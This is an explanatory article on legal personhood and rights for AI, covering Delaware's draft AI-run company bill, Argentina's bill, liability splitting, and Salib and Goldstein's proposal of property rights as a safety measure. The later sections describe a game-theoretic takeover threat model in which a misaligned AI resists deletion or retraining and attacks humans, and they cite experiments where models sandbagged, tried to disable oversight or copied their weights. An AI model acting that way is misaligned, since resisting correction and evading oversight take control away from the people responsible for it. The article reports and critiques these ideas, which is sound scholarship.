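# Legal personhood and rights for advanced AI systems

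## What legal personhood means and why the 2021 agenda raised it for AI

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Humans, companies and states are legal persons. Cars and dogs are not, so when a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner. AI systems are not currently legal persons either. Legal scholars have long debated whether they should be, and legislatures are now considering it too. The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems property and contract rights for the sake of human safety. Draft laws in Delaware and Argentina deal with companies run by AI, and some US states have passed laws that rule out AI personhood.

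The modern legal debate goes back to 1992, when the American law professor Lawrence Solum published *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. The article is built on two thought experiments, which *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* retells. In one, Solum asks what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property on someone else's behalf. In the other, an AI claims rights under the US Constitution. The trustee case is mostly about whether the arrangement would work, while the constitutional case is about whether a machine can have a claim on us, and a good answer to one may not help with the other.

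### The agenda and its authors

The Legal Priorities Project took up the question in January 2021. The idea for the organisation came in 2018 from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. The organisation started work in 2020 and is now called the Institute for Law and AI, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. Schuett (2020), in *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, described its aim as deciding which problems legal scholars should work on, and then working on them. Longtermism shaped its choice of problems. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time (*The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022).

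*Legal Priorities Research*, the 2021 agenda by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues, first argues that legal researchers neglect to rank problems by importance. Its second part covers artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and research on prioritisation itself, and its third sketches space governance and animal law for later work. The abstract asks how people can cooperate with "those whom we will never meet, but whose lives lie in our hands". This most obviously describes future human beings, but the AI chapter also asks whether, and under what conditions, AI systems could or should hold legal personhood, rights or duties, which opens the possibility that some of those lives will be digital.

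### A bundle of rights and duties

In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter, who co-wrote the agenda, use a textbook definition of personhood as the means by which the law makes or acknowledges "units" and gives them powers and capacities. Most legal systems have two kinds of unit. A natural person is a human being, who has this status simply by being human. A juridical person is a non-human entity, most often a company, to which the law gives certain rights and duties.

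Lawyers often describe what a legal person holds as a bundle, and the bundles differ a great deal. Details vary by country, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| | Adult citizen | Young child | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes, though an adult usually manages it | Yes |
| Make binding contracts | Yes | Within narrow limits | Yes, through its officers |
| Bring a lawsuit | Yes | Through an adult | Yes, through its officers |
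| Pay for harm it causes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, up to the value of its own assets |
| Vote and marry | Yes | No | No |
| Lose personhood by court order | No | No | Yes |

A legislature that wanted to make an AI system a legal person would still have to decide which rights and duties to give it. It could let the system own property and say nothing about anything else. The bundle account offers little help with this choice. *Formalizing rights and duties for legal personhood* argues that the account is too vague to show when an entity really "has" a right or a duty, and courts have run into the same difficulty. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, reasoning that rights come with duties and a chimpanzee can bear none. Critics answered that infants and people in comas bear no duties either, yet nobody doubts that they are persons.

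### Usefulness and merit

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, divides the reasons for granting legal personhood into instrumental and inherent ones. Instrumental reasons are about usefulness. For example, a company can outlive its founders, own a factory and appear in court under one name, so a claimant doesn't have to sue each shareholder. Inherent reasons hold that a being deserves personhood because of what it is, whether or not granting it is useful.

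The instrumental case for AI personhood usually starts from accountability. If a system acts in ways that its makers neither intended nor could foresee, the victim may struggle to find anyone at fault. Making the AI a legal person would at least give the victim someone to sue. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks this would weaken accountability, because the manufacturer of a self-driving car could blame the car, which owns nothing. Commerce doesn't need the new status either, since US law on electronic transactions already treats a contract that software concludes as the contract of whoever uses the software. These objections are strong against personhood for a machine with no assets, but weaker if the law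 also requires insurance or a minimum fund. Chesterman himself allows that lawmakers could set up corporate structures for AI systems if the need arose.

On the inherent case for personhood, Chesterman looks to the history of exclusion. Roman law treated slaves as property, and English common law treated a wife's legal existence as part of her husband's. Moral and political pressure led the law to extend personhood, and it might do so again for a machine that demonstrably experienced the world and could answer for its actions. Chesterman sees no such evidence so far and concludes that states could give AI systems legal personality but don't have to, and for now should not. He writes that machines do not suffer and only simulate a response, but this is hard to assert flatly when he also grants that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves.

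Martínez and Winter put the inherent argument to 1,061 US adults, telling them to assume that the AI in question could feel pleasure and pain. About 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that at least some such AI systems are persons, compared with 48% for animals and 54% for both companies and the environment. Roughly 35% would let sentient AI bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents put the protection sentient AI has now at 24 and the protection it should have at 50. Many people seem to want the law to protect sentient AI without calling it a person. The survey dates from 2021, before most respondents could have talked to a capable chatbot, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

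Writers on both sides are drawn to corporate law because it shows that a legal person need not be human. Cullen O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the agenda, had warned against the comparison more than two years before it came out, in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds* (2018). O'Keefe argued that the growth of corporate rights probably has little to teach about rights for digital minds, and expected to learn more from the history of formerly enslaved people, animals and young children. Chesterman's division helps explain why, since companies got their rights because those rights were useful to human beings.

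### Object, fictional person or non-fictional person

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) compare three legal statuses for future AI and ask which would keep the law consistent. They leave out of their argument moral status, the property of mattering for one's own sake.

The law can continue to treat an AI system as an object, as it does everywhere it has addressed the matter. The US Copyright Office and Patent Office apply this position when they refuse to accept an AI as an author or inventor. Courts have also ruled against Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who tried to register AI systems as authors and inventors. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. In *Thaler v.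 Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. All three courts were interpreting existing statutes, which legislatures can change.

Object status keeps liability on makers and users, and it gives a dangerous system no rights that could prevent its shutdown. Alexander and colleagues consider it adequate for the systems of 2025. They expect problems later, when people want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, none of which is legally possible with an object. They compare this to the position of Roman slaves, who ran businesses for their owners even though nobody could sue them under early Roman law. But demand for these things may never become large, in which case forbidding them would cause few legal problems.

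The next option is a fictional person, which is their term for what Chesterman calls a juridical one. Lawmakers would create a company or similar body around the AI system and choose its rights to suit public policy. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court, and nobody would have to settle what an AI system is or where it begins and ends. But the new person would not be the AI. A man who incorporates his art supply shop is also separate from the company, but he can control it because he is already a person. An AI system inside such a company would still be an object, with no legal power over the body set up in its name. Courts could also take away the company's rights by dissolving it, or disregard its separate status and hold its owners liable. These drawbacks matter mainly if the aim is to protect the AI rather than to give victims a defendant with money.

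A non-fictional person is one whose status the law recognises rather than creates. Human beings are the only ones so far. For an AI system, recognition would mean an official identity, perhaps through an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, and basic rights such as due process, freedom from slavery and some form of the right to life. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer this for a small class of advanced, human-like systems. They admit that someone would have to decide which systems qualify, on what criteria and by what test. It also complicates safety, because a developer could not simply recall persons the way a carmaker recalls a faulty model. They answer that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that the rights of AI systems might give way where humanity needs protection. This concession is sensible, but it weakens the main advantage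 they claim for this status over the corporate kind, which is that nobody can take the rights away.

They insist that a company cannot become a natural person, however many rights it gains. A state that chooses the corporate option as a cautious start, by recognising AI companies, is therefore not taking a first step towards recognising AI systems themselves.

### Why a longtermist would care

Legal status may be harder to correct than most bad laws, which legislatures eventually fix. Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons widens slowly and "rarely shrinks". This is less true of companies, which courts routinely dissolve, than of human beings, whom international law almost never lets a state strip of legal identity. A failed experiment with AI companies would therefore be reversible, at least in principle. But Chesterman also notes that the corporate form began as a way to limit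 risk and now protects power. A rich AI company would probably fight for its own survival, as other companies do.

Scale also matters because software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A population of digital minds might double in a fraction of the decades a human population takes, and come to outnumber us. Any legal rule set for the first few would then apply to most of the minds in existence.

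Copying also breaks rules that nobody thought of as depending on biology. Alexander and colleagues ask which copy holds the personhood when a company runs the same model in many places at once, whether a retrained model is still the same person, and whose debts survive when two systems merge. Voting raises a similar problem if a state recognises an AI system as a natural person and grants it citizenship, and the system then makes a million copies of itself before polling day. If every copy votes, whoever can pay for the most servers chooses the government. If the copies share one vote, each has a millionth of a human citizen's say, even though they may soon have different preferences. The state could restrict copying, but that would be a limit on reproduction, which few people would accept for themselves. Companies don't raise this problem because the law reserves the vote for natural persons.

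Unlike a human, an AI system may be able to be switched off for a year and then carry on as before, so long as someone keeps its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) and a record of its current state. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a long pause might not violate a system's right to continued existence, which would let a state recognise such a right and still keep an off-switch. Much would depend on who decides when the pause ends, because a permanent pause is difficult to distinguish from death.

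Shulman and Bostrom argue that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. A state that wrongly refuses to recognize digital minds can grant recognition later, though this does nothing for the minds it wronged in the meantime. If it wrongly grants them full personhood, it may have given votes, property and protection from shutdown to a fast-growing population, and could take these back only with that population's consent or by force.

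## Companies run by AI in the Delaware and Argentine proposals

The accountability argument for legal status starts from harm that nobody meant to cause. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment, with an AI agent named Luna choosing the stock, setting prices and hiring staff. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through software, payments or contracts. Suppose such an agent publishes a false food-safety warning about a rival shop, which loses its customers and closes. The rival would normally have to show that somebody was at fault, but the owner of the AI-run shop never asked for the warning, and the model's developer could not have predicted it. Even careful employers often have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit, but this rule applies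 only when an employee has done something wrong, and the law does not treat an AI agent as someone who can do wrong.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach calls this an accountability gap and argues that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot close it alone. Courts need a way to identify who is responsible, trace the cause of a loss and find money to pay for it. A legislature could meet much of this need without creating a new legal person, by making whoever deploys an agent liable for all the harm it does, regardless of fault. Supporters of AI companies therefore have to show that such companies would work better than this simpler rule.

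In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making some robots "electronic persons," an early attempt to fill the gap. The European Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

### How the Delaware company would work

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so other states watch its company law closely. In June 2026 a state committee studying business uses of AI proposed a testing ground for companies run by AI agents, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The draft bill for the testing ground, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company called an artificial intelligence company (AIC).

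An existing Delaware business would form an AIC by filing a certificate that gives the AIC's name, owner and purpose and states that an AI agent manages it. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. One chapter would allow a human owner, but only entities could apply to join the trial, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC could not own another AIC.

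The AI agent then runs the business without routine human supervision. It can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and it can decide to pay profits to the owner. It must keep a signed record of every action it takes. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. Under the draft, only the owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although the outlet lists filing lawsuits among the things the agent might do.

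The owner must also name a human representative to act on its behalf and receive legal papers. This person has no duty to watch the agent or approve its decisions. The owner can retrain the agent or dissolve the AIC at any time, and before the trial it must swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another, after which a court can dissolve the AIC if it still has no AI agent.

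The company (the AIC) is a juridical person like any other, and the AI only manages it. The company owns the assets, makes the contracts and appears in court. The draft extends the word "person" to an AI agent only where the word refers to the manager. The agent must obey the company's operating agreement, which only the company and its owner can enforce. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property in their own name, but nothing in the draft allows the agent to do so.

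Two of the draft's less noticed rules address fault. Courts would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent human would have foreseen. The rival shop would no longer have to find a human at fault. It could sue the AIC, prove that the agent published the warning, and rely on the presumptions to establish knowledge and intent. This would help victims, but it doesn't require an AIC, because a legislature could apply the same presumptions to any business that uses an AI agent.

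### Who pays when the money runs out

The owner must put enough cash into the AIC to make it "adequately capitalized". The AIC must have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or in securities it can sell quickly. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, but the draft gives no figure. Insurance is optional.

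If the AIC meets this standard when it causes harm, the owner usually has limited liability, so victims can reach the company's assets but not the owner's other assets. The owner is liable, however, if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let the AIC do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Other laws can also make the owner liable for its own conduct, such as carelessness in setting up the agent. These rules give victims little help in the case that motivated the idea, where the agent causes harm even though it stays within its purpose and the owner is careful.

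The draft is also unclear about what happens when a single loss exceeds everything the AIC owns. The owner has a continuing duty to top up the company's capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a lawsuit for $10 million. It no longer meets the capital standard, so on a literal reading the owner would have to put in more than $9 million. But the draft also protects the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Making the owner cover the loss would leave limited liability with little meaning, so the drafters probably intended the protection to prevail, though a court would have to decide.

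### The trial and its secrecy

An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the state waives some of its rules so that businesses can try something new under supervision. Each applicant would need approval from a committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State. The committee would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or people they choose. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, explain how they would shut the test down and list the rules they want waived. The agency responsible for a rule could refuse to waive it, and the state's criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply.

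Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or harm to the public. Businesses could appeal to the committee, whose decisions would be final, with no appeal to a court. Victims would keep their right to sue.

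During the trial, an AIC may test its business only with other entities, which seems to rule out a shop like Andon Market that sells to the public. It must warn these trading partners about the liability shield and tell them that Delaware does not endorse the test. A supplier who reads the warning can demand payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner. A rival shop that never chose to deal with the AIC can't do either. The accountability gap mostly affects people who have no contract with the AIC, and the warnings don't protect them.

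Records that the state receives from applicants and participants would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The state could share them with other agencies, auditors and grand juries. The public would get the certificate of formation and, within six months of the last test, a final report. Businesses understandably want to hide how their agents work, but the exemption also covers complaints and the results of investigations, which voters would need to judge whether the trial had gone well enough to extend. A claimant could presumably still ask a court to order the AIC to hand over its own records, which the owner must keep for at least two years after the trial.

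### The dispute over Delaware's draft

The public case for the AIC comes mainly from John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a ban on autonomous businesses would fail, and that giving them a legal form provides "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They point out that the modern corporation was also contested when it was new.

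Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's best argument for the draft is that an AI may be able to run a company without it. They recall that Nay argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI agent alone. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company in Delaware, because the rules contain various "human touches", according to Government Technology. Both claims could be true if a human sets up the company and then leaves the AI to run it. The realistic alternative to an AIC may then be an ordinary company run by an AI, and such a company would give its owners limited liability with no minimum capital, no supervisor and no warning to those who deal with it.

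Critics doubt that this is enough to justify the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it looked too generous and that its supporters had not made a proper case for it, as reported in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the plan was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has money at stake. Corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. These interests are a reason to want more public records than the draft would provide, though they don't make the argument wrong.

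On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the proposal, including safety assessments and records of industry's role. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, his committee complained of a "lack of transparency". Meyer's office told reporters only that it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot, which also reported that lawmakers would probably introduce the bill in 2027. The bill was still an unintroduced draft when Quinn reported on it on 19 November. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house of Delaware's legislature, because it creates a tax.

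### Argentina's promoter

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further in the *Financial Times*, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. He proposed a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots, with no need for a human shareholder, owner or director. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already recognise organisations governed by software, but Mentat notes that these still assume some human involvement.

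The bill that reached Argentina's Senate in May 2026 is more cautious than the op-ed. It keeps a human legal representative. As in the Delaware proposal, the company would be the legal person and the AI would manage it. But the promoter, the person behind the company's creation, would be liable without limit for what the company does, whereas the Delaware proposal would usually protect an owner who keeps the company adequately capitalized.

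Companies have long been legal persons, but human executives made their decisions, so a company's "will" was a convenient fiction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that a company run by an AI could make its own decisions and use its money to influence politics. This objection is strong against Milei's op-ed but weaker against the Senate bill, since a promoter who might lose everything has good reason to keep control. The requirement for a human representative is less reassuring, because someone could meet it by signing whatever the AI produces, which would change very little.

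### One company or ten

Limited liability affects how much harm happens as well as who pays for it. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which a business that could never pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to prevent that damage. Owners can make the problem worse by dividing a business into separate companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man whose fleet was split among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this division alone did not make him personally liable.

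AI makes this kind of division easier, because an owner can copy an agent instead of hiring ten managers. Imagine an activity with a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of harm. Precautions costing $60,000 a year would remove the risk. The owner can run the activity through one company, or divide both the risk and the money equally among ten:

| | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $10 million | $1 million each |
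| Yearly chance of doing $10 million of harm | 1% | 0.1% each |
| Expected yearly payment to victims | $100,000 | $1,000 each, $10,000 in all |
| Buys precautions for $60,000? | Yes | No |

The expected harm is $100,000 a year in both cases. The single company would have to pay for all of it, so it saves money by buying the precautions. Each of the ten companies can lose only $1 million, even if it does $10 million of damage. Their combined expected liability is therefore only $10,000 a year, so they skip the precautions and leave victims with an expected $90,000 of losses a year. Delaware's annual tax wouldn't change the decision, because ten AICs would pay $9,000 more in tax than one but save $50,000 by going without precautions.

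Now suppose that all ten companies use the same AI model, and a single defect makes them fail at once. If each company's own risk stays at 0.1%, the averages do not change, but $10 million of harm about once a century becomes $100 million of harm once in a thousand years. The ten companies still have only $10 million between them.

This matters most for insurance, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. If the law required full cover, the ten companies would pay about $100,000 a year in premiums, plus the insurer's costs, and a sensible insurer would charge far less to companies that took precautions. The insurer could usually expect to pay one claim at a time, but a shared defect would require it to pay $100 million at once, which might bankrupt it. The companies may also be unable to fix the model. The developer would then have to take the precautions, and it has little reason to do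 so unless it is liable too.

During Delaware's trial, the committee could refuse to approve ten thinly funded copies of one business, or the Secretary of State could set a high minimum. A permanent law with no committee would lose the first check. Argentina's unlimited liability removes the advantage of splitting, since a promoter with $10 million expects to pay the full $100,000 however many companies there are. But a promoter who owns almost nothing has little to lose, and a rich investor might pay such a person to take the role. The law would then need to extend unlimited liability to the investor or require insurance.

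### Duties without personhood

Lawmakers could instead give AI agents legal duties without involving rights or companies. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors at the Institute for Law and AI propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the user orders them to. They worry most about AI "henchmen", agents so loyal that they will commit crimes for whoever controls them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned, so its refusal has to come from its design.

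Personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, so the law can impose the duties without granting the rights. Delaware's draft already does this to a small extent by binding the agent to an operating agreement that the agent cannot enforce. Designing agents to follow the law also aims to prevent harm, while an AIC mostly helps the victim afterwards. But this approach depends on developers being able to build agents that reliably recognise and obey the law, which present alignment methods cannot guarantee.

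It also leaves compensation unsolved. An agent that owes duties but owns nothing cannot pay damages, and an agent can cause serious losses without breaking any law. If the agent does break a law, its duty could supply the step missing from the rival shop's case, because a court could find that the agent had done wrong and make the business that deployed it pay, as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. The legislature would have to write that rule, and the business would need enough money or insurance to cover the loss.

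## Property and contract rights for AI as a safety measure

In both the Delaware and the Argentine proposals, the company holds the rights and the AI that runs it owns nothing. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, would give rights to the AI itself. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) argues that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They think these rights would make such systems less likely to attack humans.

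The safety argument for giving AI property and contract rights concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers and users do not want. Developers don't write goals into an AI directly. They reward good behaviour during training, and the system may learn something that only correlates with the reward. OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

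### Why each side would attack first

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has reason to replace even a partly misaligned system. Deleting the AI or retraining it to want something else would stop it from reaching its current goal, so a capable system has reason to resist. But courts and police would back the owner, so an AI that fought off only its owner would soon face the government. It would do better to disable everyone who might intervene, and humans who foresee this would do better to disable the AI first. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

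Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AI. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
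| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual attack is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither side could do better by changing its own choice.

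The numbers are invented, and at this stage only their order matters. The order rests on three assumptions: a successful attacker gains more than it spends, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation. In the assurance game, for example, peace is stable even without rights, as long as each side trusts the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

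### Trade as an alternative to war

Humans and AI could not simply sign a peace treaty, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. At present, nobody has to honour such a deal with an AI, and its owner may take whatever the AI earns.

Each deal is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest deal is worth 3 to each side, and making no deal is worth 1. Someone who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other side with nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage deters people from robbing or destroying it.

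Trade can continue, so its small gains can add up to more than the one-time gain of 5,000 from a successful attack. At 3 per deal, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals and can still make more.

In this model, rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it does better by attacking whenever it thinks humans are more likely than not to attack.

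The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value a gain now more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed before peace is the better choice. This is too optimistic. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006), and trade never becomes worth more than attacking. A 0.06% chance per deal that the other side attacks has about the same effect. If deals were worth 30 each, these rates would have to reach 0.6% to have that effect. The argument therefore depends on how much trade is worth compared with conquest, which can't be learned from invented payoffs.

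Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities, and humans and advanced AI would not.

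### Why good treatment would not be enough

A simpler reform would protect AI systems from deletion and needless harm, much as animal cruelty laws protect animals, but let owners direct all of the systems' work. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, an AI that obeys and lets humans exploit it gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This looks like an odd kind of peace, because the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking humans if they stopped exploiting it.

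Keeping an AI obedient by treating it better is a fragile arrangement. Suppose the payoff from a surprise attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, and they would prefer the arrangement only if they kept more than 3,000 for themselves, but the total is too small for both. And because every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves humans with less, the AI would expect them to withdraw it once they had to give up more. Contracts are more credible because both sides lose if trade ends.

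Salib and Goldstein may overstate this contrast, since governments can seize a trader's wealth too. They mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when loans came due. They reply that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that trade becomes unprofitable, because the trade is worth more than the money they would take. But there is more to seize as the AI becomes richer.

### Which systems would qualify and what they would owe

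Salib and Goldstein propose these rights for AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have "moderate" power. A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot in a war with humans. Humans can reliably control a weaker system, and a much stronger one might have no reason to bargain. Their manuscript's example of a weak system is GPT-4, but far more capable models have come out since. They concede that it will be hard to know when a moderately powerful system is about to arrive. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, starting as soon as an AI can benefit from using them. Granting rights before an AI is strong enough to force humans to trade would show that humans intend to trade anyway.

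The safety argument for these rights requires only that the AI act in ways that serve its goals, not that it be conscious. People can observe how an AI acts, whereas experts disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it. Companies have no feelings and still respond to fines, but they do so through managers and shareholders who want money, so they are weak evidence that software would respond to them too.

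AI systems with these rights would also have duties. An AI could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. It might have to record how it uses computing power, cooperate with monitoring and give regulators copies of its weights. O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to build obedience to law into an agent, while Salib and Goldstein rely on penalties, which work only if the AI has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would set each penalty according to how much the violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, since it might cause no immediate harm. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

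In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib why any company would build an AI that could leave and work for itself. Salib agreed that some companies would stop, or move to a country without such rights. Alternatively, the AI could owe its maker a share of its revenue up to a cap, which would preserve some incentive to build. Salib accepted that this would also make trade slightly less rewarding, which could lead to conflict if the two sides only slightly preferred peace to war.

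### An AI far stronger than humans

Trade restrains an AI only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans could still have something to offer long after AI does every job better than they do, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power to find primes.

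Property and contract rights work as a safety measure only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can pay humans in food, energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, it has better uses for the power that keeps humans alive, and it would do better to take over the power stations. Filan added that wages could fall below what people need to live, and that explaining a task to a human might take more effort than doing it. Salib accepted that both could happen.

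Comparative advantage shows that a powerful AI can gain more by trading with humans than by doing without them, but the AI would also compare trade with taking what humans own. Salib and Goldstein reply that war would still be destructive. In their example, it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from war and humans can expect 4%. A peaceful division could still leave both better off than war, but humans could keep at most 24%.

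"AI Rights for Human Safety" suggests that humans could make war more damaging, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI more than it would hurt humans, provided the AI couldn't disable the system first. The paper accepts that rights would do nothing against an AI that could win quickly and with few losses.

### Gaining power through lawful wealth

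An AI that can own property could build up wealth and use it to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that the delay could leave humans worse off, because humans might have beaten the weaker AI and would lose to the stronger one.

War between humans and AI is practically certain only under the payoffs that proponents of property and contract rights assume. If the chance were 5%, rights that let an AI grow much stronger could easily add more danger than they removed. Proponents also say that giving rights to weak systems is fairly safe, because a system that needed only money to become a threat wasn't really weak. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help a legislature that has to classify a system before granting it rights.

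The game has no option between trade and attack. An AI could buy most of a country's farmland, power stations and newspapers without breaking a contract, and this would count as peace in the game. The AI's legal duties would have to prevent this, and regulators would have to enforce those duties against what might be the richest party in the economy.

Taking back property and contract rights would be hard once AI systems were part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite to revoke these rights if an AI did something terrible. That prospect might reassure humans, but it would also give peaceful AI systems a reason to doubt that their own rights would last.

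### Whether AI systems respond to legal incentives

Salib and Goldstein offer little direct evidence that present systems would respond to fines or contracts. They cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. Some models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy their weights to another server. This suggests that models sometimes act to protect a goal, although one of the studies tested goals that came from the models' instructions. The experiments don't show that a fine would deter models or that a contract would win their cooperation. Companies run by AI might eventually provide evidence, but under Delaware's draft the company would pay any fine, and the AI agent running it would lose nothing of its own.

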